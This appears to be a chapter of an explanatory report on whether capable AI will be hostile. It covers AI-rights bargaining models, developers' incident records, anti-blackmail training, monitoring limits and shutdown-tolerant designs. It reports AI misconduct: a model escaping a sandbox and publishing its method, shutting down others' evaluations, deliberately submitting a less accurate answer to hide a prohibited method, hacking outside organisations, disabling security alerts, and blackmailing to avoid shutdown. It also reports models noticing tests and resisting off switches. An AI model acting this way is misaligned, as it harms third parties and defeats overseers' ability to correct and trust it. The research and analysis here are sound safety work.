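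In their model, people and the AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack, because either would stop it from achieving its goals. They assume that each side would attack as hard as it could, since an enemy that recovered might strike back. The payoffs are:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
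| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, its payoff is 5,000 for attacking and 3,000 for leaving them alone. If people attack, its payoff is 1,000 for attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever people do, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

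The result depends on how the payoffs rank, not on their exact size. Salib and Goldstein assume that a surprise attack brings a large advantage. If an attack brought only 2,500, perhaps because it would wreck many of the computers and factories the attacker wanted, each side would do best to leave the other alone as long as it expected the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. The table also leaves out bargaining, so it fits a world where neither side would believe the other's offers.

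Giving AI a right not to be shut down might keep people safe only while they exploited the AI. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a right would guarantee an obedient AI a payoff of 1,500, while people would get 3,500 from its work. The AI would then prefer obeying to going to war, which would give it 1,000, and people would prefer using the AI to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000. But if people became kinder and let the AI pursue its own goals, it could gain 5,000 by attacking them.

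This solution is also fragile. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, leaving them with less than 3,000, so they would no longer want the arrangement. People could also withdraw the right whenever it became burdensome, and the AI would know that.

### Peace through small deals

Salib and Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems three legal powers that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue those who harm them. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce an ordinary sale, because it would still exist after one side cheated. For example, people could give the AI some computing time for its own projects in exchange for a vaccine.

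In one example, an honest sale is worth 3 to each side. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, so nobody risks trading. If the seller can sue, a buyer who cheats gets only 2. The AI also needs property rights so that its owner can't confiscate what it earns, and the right to sue so that people can't force it into a bad deal by threatening to destroy it.

Each side gains only 3 from a sale, compared with 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. But a war can happen only once, while people and AI can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 sales, each side has gained 5,001, and the gains continue. Both would then do better by trading forever than by attacking.

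This assumes that the trade will last. Salib and Goldstein say that if the two sides valued future gains less than present ones, they could make up for it with more sales. But if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that each sale would be the last, the total expected gain would be only 3,000, and attacking would bring a larger gain however long the two sides had planned to trade. With their numbers, that chance has to be below 1 in 1,667 for trade to be the better choice. Larger deals would raise this limit, so the argument works best if people and AI do a lot of valuable business.

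Peace also requires trust, because a side that expects an attack still does better to fight. Suppose trade is worth 10,000 to the AI in the long run, and the other payoffs stay the same. The AI does better by trading unless it thinks people are more than 83% likely to attack. If trade is worth only 5,100, the AI does better by attacking once it thinks that chance is above 9%. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights before AI becomes dangerous. People would have to give something up to do this, so an AI could take it as a sign that they meant to keep the peace.

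Rights would also give AI something to lose. A court could fine an AI that owned property or ban it from some kinds of business, and the law could forbid it from making itself more powerful without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI rights to privacy, to improve itself or to copy itself freely, because these rights could quickly upset the balance of power.

There is good evidence that trade can reduce conflict between groups of people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In one experiment, researchers gave Israelis a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade, which made them more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence doesn't show what happens when one group can replace everything the other sells.

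### When people have little left to sell

The proposal is weakest under full automation, because the AI could then do any work it might otherwise buy from people. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft post on the Effective Altruism Forum, changes the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's table to show how much dependence is required for the argument to hold. In one version, the AI manages supply chains and helps run the power grid, while people still run the power plants and data centres. The AI gets 3,500 from peace but 4,000 from a surprise attack, so it attacks. People expect this and attack too, which leaves each side with 500.

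In the other version, the AI relies on human workers to maintain and expand its data centres. It gets 4,000 from peace and 3,000 from a surprise attack, so peace can last. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that some dependence may not be enough to keep the peace. Full automation could move the world from the safer version towards the more dangerous one.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people have nothing to offer. People could sell land and other resources, but only until the AI had bought what it wanted. After that, the scheme would depend on the AI having a reason to buy human work. They think it might have one for a long time, because of comparative advantage. Like Smith, they accept that this reason disappears if the AI is short of energy instead of chips, but they say a very capable AI might end such a shortage by inventing fusion reactors.

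The larger difficulty is that the AI could keep producing after a war. In Salib and Goldstein's table, the winner gets 5,000 and the game ends. But an AI that could do every job would go on building and earning without people, so by attacking it would lose only the extra gain from trading with them. Suppose it gets 3 from each deal with people and could get 2.9 by using its own machines. It would then lose only 0.1 per deal, so it would take 50,000 deals, not 1,667, to match the 5,000. As the earlier example of Ana and the thousand robots showed, competition among machines can shrink that extra gain to nothing.

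Daniel Filan (2025) raised a related worry with Salib in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. If AI will one day be far stronger than people and want their things, people may decide to strike first, and AI may strike before they do. Salib said he was "medium worried" about this. He agreed that if both sides can see a date in the near future when trade will no longer be worthwhile, they have a reason to fight now. He also agreed that human wages could fall below what people need to live on.

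Salib replies that if neither side can tell when trade will end, or the end is millions of years away, they can treat the trade as lasting indefinitely. Filan points out that this might be a reason not to investigate when it will end. Salib thinks it is probably better to know more, because people could use the years of profitable trade to shape what follows. For example, they might grant rights to the first AGI only if it accepted rules that slowed further AI progress.

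Salib also gives the example of the United States, which could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources but buys Guatemalan coffee instead, because even an easy war costs more than trade. The example supports his claim that a strong party may leave a weak one alone. But the United States cannot yet grow coffee with machines that cost almost nothing to run, and it would also have to worry about how its own voters and other countries would react to a war.

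If trade becomes less valuable to the AI, people could try to make war more damaging to it. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI defeated humanity. People could live without the most advanced chips more easily than the AI could. In the example where the AI would accept nothing under 94, raising its losses from war from 1 to 30 would lower that figure to 65. However, building the system would shift the balance of power, so the AI would have a reason to attack before people finished it.

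The rights might also help the AI grow strong enough to win. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI of moderate power would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst the rights would delay the war. They admit that the delay could make things worse, because people might have won the earlier war. They still think the benefits are likely to outweigh this risk, especially if the law stops the AI from using its wealth to gain power.

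In the ten-year example, people expected 490 from attacking at once and at most 146 from waiting. Waiting would become the better choice only if trade added about 35 to each year's 100 and people received all of it. That might happen, since an AI that could cure cancer would have a lot to sell. Trade could then give people a strong reason not to attack, even if the AI gained little from it. The AI would have less need to strike first in self-defence, but it would still have a reason to take what people own if it could do so with little loss to itself.

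Some people who want full automation are also among the supporters of such rights. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) interviewed the chief of staff of Mechanize about a blog post in favor of letting AI own property.

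## Have AI systems become less friendly as they became more capable?

Bargaining models predict an AI's behavior from its interests, but companies also have records of what their AI systems have done, in tests and at work. Those records involve both how often a system misbehaves, for example by lying to its user or using a password without permission, and how much harm it could do when it misbehaves. Anthropic's recent systems mostly misbehave less often than its older ones, but they could do far more damage.

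### Fewer incidents, more damage

Suppose a company gives an AI a million tasks a year. An older model misbehaves once in every 1,000 tasks, and since it only drafts documents, each incident costs $100 to fix. A newer model misbehaves once in every 10,000 tasks, but it runs the company's servers, so each incident costs $10,000.

| | Tasks a year | Misbehaves | Cost of an incident | Expected cost a year |
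|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $100,000 |
| Newer model | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Newer model, used more | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |

Misbehaviour falls tenfold, but each incident does a hundred times as much damage, so the expected damage rises tenfold. The last row accounts for people giving more work to a system they trust.

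Some attempts at harm also fail because a safeguard stops them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) estimates the chance that a model will attempt something harmful separately from the chance that the attempt will succeed. Including both gives

$$\text{expected harm}=N\times r\times s\times h$$

where N is the number of tasks, r is the share of them in which the system attempts something harmful, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm it then does. Greater capability tends to raise N, s and h. Better training can lower r, but the expected harm still grows unless r falls as fast as the other three together rise.

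An average is a reasonable guide to the cost of broken servers, which a company can repair, but a poor guide to something permanent, such as people losing control of their future, because that only has to happen once. If the chance were one in a million per task, it would be more than 99.99% likely to happen at least once in ten million tasks.

### The best-behaved model and the riskiest

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview. In its system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic described it as the best-aligned model the company had released, by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure. The company also wrote that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

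Anthropic explains this with an analogy to mountain guides. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs in more remote places. Similarly, Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking, so it could do more damage if it acted badly. It often solved problems in ways that ordinary users would find hard to follow. And because it was usually reliable, people gave it more access and checked on it less often.

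Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents when its own staff used the model, nearly all of them with earlier versions. In one test, the model was told to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, but it also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. On another occasion, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation running on a server, and it shut down all the similar evaluations that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

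Early versions sometimes hid what they had done. One came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, and wrote in its reasoning that it should make sure the answer it submitted wasn't too accurate. Anthropic found such cover-ups in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, and saw no clear case in the final version. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

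Anthropic did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to its staff. They looked safer than other recent models in every test that isolated the model's choices. But the incidents happened in long sessions on networked computers, which the automated tests struggled to imitate. The company had measured r fairly well, at least for short tasks, but had underestimated how much harm a rare failure could do.

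Anthropic's overall risk ratings have since gone up. In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, also rated the risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, because recent incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain.

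Behaviour has not improved with every release either. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, released in June, and found that it behaved about as well as the company's Opus 4.8 model and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic was judging its own products, but the results suggest that greater capability doesn't reliably make behaviour better or worse.

### What the agents were trying to do

After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that Mythos Preview had been trying to finish its users' tasks by unwanted means, and had no unrelated hidden goal. Reports about OpenAI's agents describe similar motives. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes work by METR and the safety group Redwood Research on the OpenAI agents that attacked another AI company in July. It reports that the agents mostly wanted to learn how a test scored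 them so that they could trick it, and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In October, OpenAI disclosed cases like the one in its *How we measure alignment*, where an agent switched off security alerts because a user had asked it not to send messages on an office chat service.

Three other developers, Google, Meta and Anthropic, reported in 2026 that their models had hacked into outside organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked into three organisations. That is a very low rate, but the break-ins were real, and the organisations had not agreed to take part.

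An agent can be hostile without hating anyone, like a builder who cuts through a neighbour's fence to finish a job on time. AI agents that break into a company to get a better score are doing something similar on a small scale.

This is some evidence for instrumental convergence, because the agents had modest goals, such as passing a test, and sought extra access and information to achieve them. It is weaker evidence that AI would seek power until humanity lost control. The goals investigators found were tied to particular tasks, and none of these accounts describes an agent trying to gain lasting power for itself.

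### Wrong goals or a mess

A system can also fail because it is erratic. A takeover would require an AI to pursue the same harmful goal through a very large number of steps, so it matters whether more capable systems fail consistently or at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

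Bias is the part of a model's error that is the same every time, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues use the term error-incoherence for the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are completely inconsistent.

For example, suppose two models each fail, on average, one of the ten tests that check a piece of software. One model always fails the same test, so its whole error of 0.1 is bias. The other fails each test 10% of the time, at random. On each test, its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Its error is also 0.1, but 90% of that comes from variance.

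Hägele and colleagues usually gave a model each task at least 30 times. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions meant to reveal attitudes relevant to safety, such as how a model responds to being disconnected. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese family of models.

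The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, but a similar pattern appeared among a model's attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were much less consistent than those with less, although they were about as accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. As these models got larger, they quickly got better at heading toward the minimum on average, but their consistency improved more slowly.

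They conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue the wrong goal consistently. If so, that weakens the case for expecting a hostile AI, because an erratic system would find it hard to carry out a long plan against people. It lowers the expected harm much less, since an unpredictable system in charge of a power station could kill people without planning to.

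Inconsistency can also be reduced. Averaging several answers from o4-mini to the same question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so ten answers left a tenth of it. This is harder in the real world, where an agent can't send ten versions of an email and average the results. But people can build in other checks, and so can a capable AI.

A model that fails inconsistently may still be able to follow a plan, because error-incoherence describes only a model's errors. The best models couldn't finish week-long tasks if they lost track of their goals every few minutes. The same ability to stay on track would help a model pursue a harmful goal if it had one.

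Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit of their study. They believe the training objective in their tasks matched what people wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, they worry that this mistake would come to dominate as models improve, because a better model would pursue the wrong target more accurately. That resembles the OpenAI agents, which aimed to trick the scoring. The two results are compatible because a model may be erratic on a hard exam question and still pursue a high score very persistently.

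### Teaching good conduct

Developers can try to lower r by training, and one well-documented attempt targeted blackmail. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in a fictional scenario in which an AI with access to an office's email learned that an engineer was having an affair and was going to shut it down. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of later work, reports that Claude Opus 4 misbehaved up to 96% of the time.

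*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that had the goal of serving American interests. The model reasoned that it could not do so if it were shut down, and that threatening to reveal the affair was the most effective response. Bostrom's imaginary sand counter would resist shutdown for much the same reason.

But Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in the safety training. At that time, Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of an AI using tools such as email. In unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. On this view, greater capability was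 only an indirect cause, because it allowed developers to put models to new uses that their safety training didn't cover.

They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and tested, in three fictional scenarios, whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
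| Similar examples in which the AI explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A much larger set of examples with reasons | about 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising people on ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Examples of the right action helped only a little, while examples that included good reasons helped a lot. Conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice were about as effective as a set of explained examples 28 times as large, even though they were much less like the test. The quality of the AI's reasoning mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

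In another experiment, training a model on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and had nothing to do with blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training by trial and reward.

Training on situations close to the test could make a model look much safer than it is. It nearly eliminated the behaviour in the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than its successor, Opus 4.5, in situations very different from the test.

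Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, is less optimistic about the general pattern. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the blackmail results, because Lindsey's judgement is about how often training transfers widely, while Kutasov and colleagues found that it can. They tried many kinds of training, and several of the obvious ones failed to transfer.

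Other misbehaviour remained after Anthropic had dealt with blackmail. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Kutasov and colleagues also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its scoring if its training rewarded that. OpenAI's agents carried out their most serious attack to exploit such flaws, so the best evidence that training can teach good conduct comes from a different kind of failure.

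### Behaviour under test

The measured rates are useful only if systems behave the same way outside tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers found internal signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, although it hadn't written this. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves the rest of the time.

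Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. OpenAI found that models which often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the exact rates were wrong. OpenAI adds that a setting which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

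Researchers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Lindsey warns that this is becoming less reliable, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore works on methods that inspect a model's internal activity. Such methods showed signs of concealment in the early versions of Mythos Preview even where the written reasoning was ambiguous.

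A falling rate of observed misbehaviour could therefore mean that models are behaving better or that people are noticing less of the misbehaviour. The improvement in the blackmail results is probably real, since Kutasov and colleagues used models whose general training ended before Anthropic published the test. It is harder to be sure that the newest models have really improved.

### Systems that still need people

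Every system in these studies depended on people, who could switch it off, retrain it or take away its access. An AI that ran its own power stations and chip factories would depend on people much less, and its good behaviour might not last.

A system with bad goals might behave well simply because misbehaving would leave it worse off. Anthropic considers whether a model might hold off misbehaving for many months because it could get caught. The company thinks this is very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because they were not good enough at hiding things to do it without slips that would have given a warning. It gives this reassurance less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability was larger than between earlier releases.

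The incidents are some evidence that today's models are not patiently hiding bad goals. A system waiting for its chance would be unlikely to post its escape method on public websites. If the models are that reckless, their usual good behaviour is probably not a pretence. This evidence would be weaker if developers trained away the recklessness but left a bad goal in place.

Another reason for caution is that people caused much of the improvement. The blackmail rate fell because Anthropic's researchers studied the problem and changed the training. Anthropic also changed Mythos Preview's training several times in response to the incidents. The record therefore shows how AI behaves when people can keep correcting it. If a self-sufficient AI refused correction, people might have no chance to fix the next version.

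Independence would also be unlike anything in the model's training. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to a network that learns to recognise forks from photographs. Recognising a new fork of a similar design is easy, and most tests of AI models are about that close to their training. Recognising a wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table, is much harder. Hoping that a model trained as a chatbot will still behave well when it runs the world is more like expecting the network to recognise the wooden fork.

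However, avoiding a catastrophe may not require very subtle values. *Giving AIs safe motivations* points out that sabotage, harming people and trying to take over the world would flagrantly break most reasonable instructions. An AI that had learned only to follow instructions would avoid these actions, and developers can test the instructions in detail. This is a good reason to think that the most serious misbehaviour is easier to prevent than clever but questionable shortcuts. But this depends on the AI still following instructions when nobody can enforce them, and early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally tried to get around obstacles after explicit warnings not to.

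Most of these tests also measure whether a system breaks rules. Besides following rules, a friendly AI would have to provide for people once they had nothing left to sell. Even slight concern for people might be enough if sparing them took very few resources, but a model can pass a blackmail test without any concern for them.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future systems. If he had to choose between what the model Claude 3 Opus would want and what an average person would want, each after gaining much more knowledge and reflecting much more, he would probably choose the model's wishes, though he thinks it would be close.

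## Could an AI replace workers across the economy without being a threat?

Training can improve an AI's conduct, but developers cannot yet be sure that the improvement will last. Another approach is to build systems that could do little harm even if their training failed, such as systems that only answer questions or that stop when a task ends. These systems might still do a lot of paid work. The argument against relying on them is that customers pay for AI that can do hard tasks, and the traits needed for those tasks also make an AI dangerous.

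### Tenacity

OpenAI tested whether its model o1 was too good at breaking into computers. In one challenge, o1 had to break into a program on another machine and retrieve a hidden line of text. A fault in the test had kept the program from starting, so the challenge could not be solved as intended. o1 scanned the network and found that, because of a mistake in the setup, it could access the software that controlled the test machines. It used that software to start the program with an instruction to print the hidden text.

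In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that an OpenAI model got around a broken test because of ordinary training. OpenAI had rewarded chains of reasoning that led to correct answers on hard questions, which taught the model to notice errors, go back and look for another way. He compares it with the chess program Stockfish, which defends every pawn without any emotion. Someone could build a version that gave up a pawn when it was certain to win, but that version would be no simpler. He concludes that training an AI on harder and harder problems makes it more tenacious by default, and that an AI without tenacity won't cure cancer.

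Stockfish also shows a limit to the argument. It never tries to stop its owner from closing the program, even when it is winning, because it searches only through chess moves. A tenacious system uses whatever means it has, and people decide much of what it has. This is reassuring about a chess program but much less so about an AI that runs a company, which would have money, staff and lawyers.

Yudkowsky also doubts that we can learn much from modest behaviour in systems that have never had a chance to do more. A friend may seem to have no wish to rule the world, but they have never had the opportunity. He allows that training might produce a model that works hard on straightforward problems like those it was trained on, without doing anything strange, until it became clever enough to reflect on what its developers had done to it.

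### Tools and agents

A tool AI gives information or advice, and a person decides what to do with it. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such systems would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. For example, if a system proposes 50,000 small decisions a day and a person can properly review 500, the owner has to employ 100 reviewers. An agent can also learn more, because it can choose what to look at next. An agent diagnosing a faulty engine can run the engine again and take another reading, while a tool has to work from the readings it receives.

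A good reply is that a very intelligent system could exist without pursuing goals, because prediction doesn't require an agent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that today's systems get their intelligence mainly from being trained to predict a huge body of text. Developers then use other methods, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), to bring out abilities the model already has.

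But the later stages of training add a lot of capability. Pachocki accepts that step-by-step reasoning has greatly increased what models can do without making them better at predicting text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, predicted text about equally well. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the later stages, which Yudkowsky blames for tenacity. Prediction has improved again since GPT-5.3.

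Companies also have a commercial reason to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want it.

### One warehouse

How much work an AI could do without being an agent depends on the work. Consider a warehouse with 100 employees. Some of their tasks are bounded, meaning that they have a clear end, use known means and produce a result that somebody can check. Packing a box is a bounded task, and so is forecasting next week's orders. Other tasks are open-ended responsibilities, in which someone has to keep things going whatever happens. The numbers here are invented:

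| Work | People now | People still needed | What the remaining people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and packing goods | 70 | 3 | Deal with spills, jams and odd items |
| Invoices and customer messages | 10 | 1 | Settle disputes |
| Forecasting and ordering | 6 | 1 | Find a new supplier when one fails |
| Repairs | 6 | 2 | Fix faults nobody has seen before |
| Security | 5 | 2 | Confront intruders |
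| Management | 3 | 3 | Answer for the whole business |

Bounded systems replace 88 of the 100 workers, and none of those systems needs a plan that lasts beyond its task. To replace the other 12, the owner would have to give a system control of the money, the contracts and the doors, and tell it to keep the business profitable. That system would have both a reason and the means to stay switched on and gather resources.

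If every workplace kept 12 people in 100, about 360 million of the world's three billion or so workers would still have their present jobs. The change would be disastrous or liberating for the rest, depending on how they got their income. Some might find new work. The warehouse could keep all 100 employees if it shipped about eight times as many parcels, but people may not want that many. Displacing most workers therefore seems possible without any system that could threaten humanity.

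Replacing all workers is different, because some jobs consist of exercising power over other people. A police force has to be able to overcome anyone who resists arrest, and an army has to be able to defeat other armies. The head of a large firm has to raise money, persuade officials and outmanoeuvre rivals. An AI researcher has to be able to design new AI systems, so an AI that can do this job could build one without the limits people placed on it. An AI that does these jobs at least as well as people has dangerous abilities by definition.

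Competition would push the warehouse owner to replace the last 12 people. If they cost $60,000 each, they cost $720,000 a year in total. A warehouse that makes a $600,000 annual profit with them would make $1.32 million without them, so a rival willing to run without them could cut its prices and take the owner's customers. But if insurers charged an unstaffed warehouse an extra $1 million a year, keeping the 12 would be cheaper, and competition would push the owner to keep them.

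### Many limited services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not be a single agent. He pictured a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might propose designs for a bridge, others would look for faults in them, and people would choose among them. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep expanding to new kinds of work without any one system having plans of its own.

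In the warehouse, one service would forecast orders, another would plan routes for the robots and a third would check the plans. A route planner that runs for ten minutes and then ends has little to gain from taking over a power station. Separate systems that check each other also make a harmful plan harder to hide, unless they cooperate to hide it.

This approach could take over the 88 jobs and probably more, since people can break up many responsibilities into smaller tasks. Drexler still takes the danger from agents seriously. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". The post also warns that anyone who knew how to build safe general systems, whether from tools or not, could probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents.

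AI has also developed differently from how Drexler pictured it. Companies train one general model and sell it for many purposes, so the model that answers customers' messages can also write software and plan a military campaign. Its instructions and permissions limit it to one service, and a firm can change those in an afternoon. The owner who wants to save $720,000 needs only to connect the existing services and put another copy of the model in charge of them. Drexler's design stops short of full automation only while people stay in charge of the services, and competition gives them a reason to hand over that role.

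### A scientist that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, who led the international survey of AI safety, proposes a more radical design with Cohen and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" is designed to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part of the system generates theories to explain what people have observed. Another part weighs those theories to answer questions, and gives probabilities instead of confident guesses. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that a drug will damage the liver, the system should report a risk of about 50%. A model that had learned to please its users might pick whichever answer they preferred.

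Such a system could take over a lot of mental work, including forecasting, diagnosis and much of research. But it couldn't move a box or sign a contract, so on its own it would fall far short of full automation.

However, people could quite easily turn an AI that only answers questions into an agent. A short program could ask it "What would profits be if we did this?" about a thousand possible plans, carry out the best one, and start again the next day. According to *Tools want to become agents*, even asking for one good plan could be enough. The best plan for reaching a goal makes the best use of everything the owner has, including the AI itself, which is the owner's most powerful possession, so the plan may begin by giving the AI access to the bank account. Questions about what is true seem safer than questions about what to do, but customers will want to ask both.

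Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI to guard other systems. An ordinary agent would do the work, and the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm and block those that were too risky. Suppose the agents in a chain of warehouses take 10 million actions a year. If the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm per action, they could cause an average of up to ten serious harms a year, compared with at most one a century if the limit is one in a billion.

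This arrangement could do every job, but its safety would depend entirely on the guard. The guard would have to judge tiny probabilities accurately in new situations, while a tenacious agent kept looking for actions the guard would approve. A strict limit on those probabilities would also block many harmless actions, and each blocked action would cost the firm money. A firm under pressure from a rival could loosen the limit from one in a billion to one in a million without anybody noticing a difference for months.

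### Agents that accept being switched off

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing an agent's reason to resist shutdown without limiting its abilities. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proves that agents that satisfy a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of an off switch, even when they have to give something up to do so. His solution is an agent that has no preference between running for a short time and a long time, but still prefers doing more to doing less within any given length of time.

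A person can have no preference between two things without finding them exactly equal. Someone may be unable to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, and still be unable to choose if the law firm offered another $100. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the $100 would have settled it. Thornley wants agents to treat short and long lives this way, so that a small advantage wouldn't make them prefer the longer one.

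*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) considers an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent would ignore how likely it was to run for each length of time and consider only how well it would do in each case. Suppose a warehouse agent of this kind can either get on with its work or first spend an hour disabling its off switch. Disabling the switch would make a longer run more likely, but the agent would ignore that. It would lose an hour of work however long it ran, so it would leave the switch alone.

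| | Gets on with its work | Disables the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels if it stops tonight | 100 | 90 |
| Parcels if it runs all month | 3,000 | 2,990 |
| Chance that it stops tonight | 50% | 1% |

An agent that maximises parcels expects 1,550 from working and about 2,961 from disabling the switch, so it disables the switch. Thornley's agent ignores the last row. It works, because working is better both if it stops tonight and if it runs all month.

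Thornley, Roman and colleagues tried to train this preference in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). Simple agents collected coins in a small grid, where they could press a button to delay their shutdown. The agents faced the same grid several times, and the reward shrank each time they repeated a choice of how long to run. They learned the best strategy, which was to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible each time. This task is much simpler than work in a company, and a more capable agent might learn the pattern only for situations that resemble its training.

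Like an agent guarded by a Scientist AI, Thornley's agent could do any job. The design also reduces the agent's output only slightly, so competition would give firms less reason to abandon it. But the design doesn't make the agent friendly. While it runs, it may still take things that people need if that raises its output, and someone has to notice and switch it off. The proposal covers only shutdown. If the owner took away the agent's access to the forklifts, it would keep running but deliver fewer parcels, so it might resist. An agent that did AI research might also build a successor that lacked the unusual preference.

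The off switch is also less useful once people depend on the agent. Turning off a system that runs one warehouse delays some parcels, but turning off one that runs a country's hospitals and power stations could kill people, so whoever was in charge might hesitate for too long.

### AI that raises the value of workers

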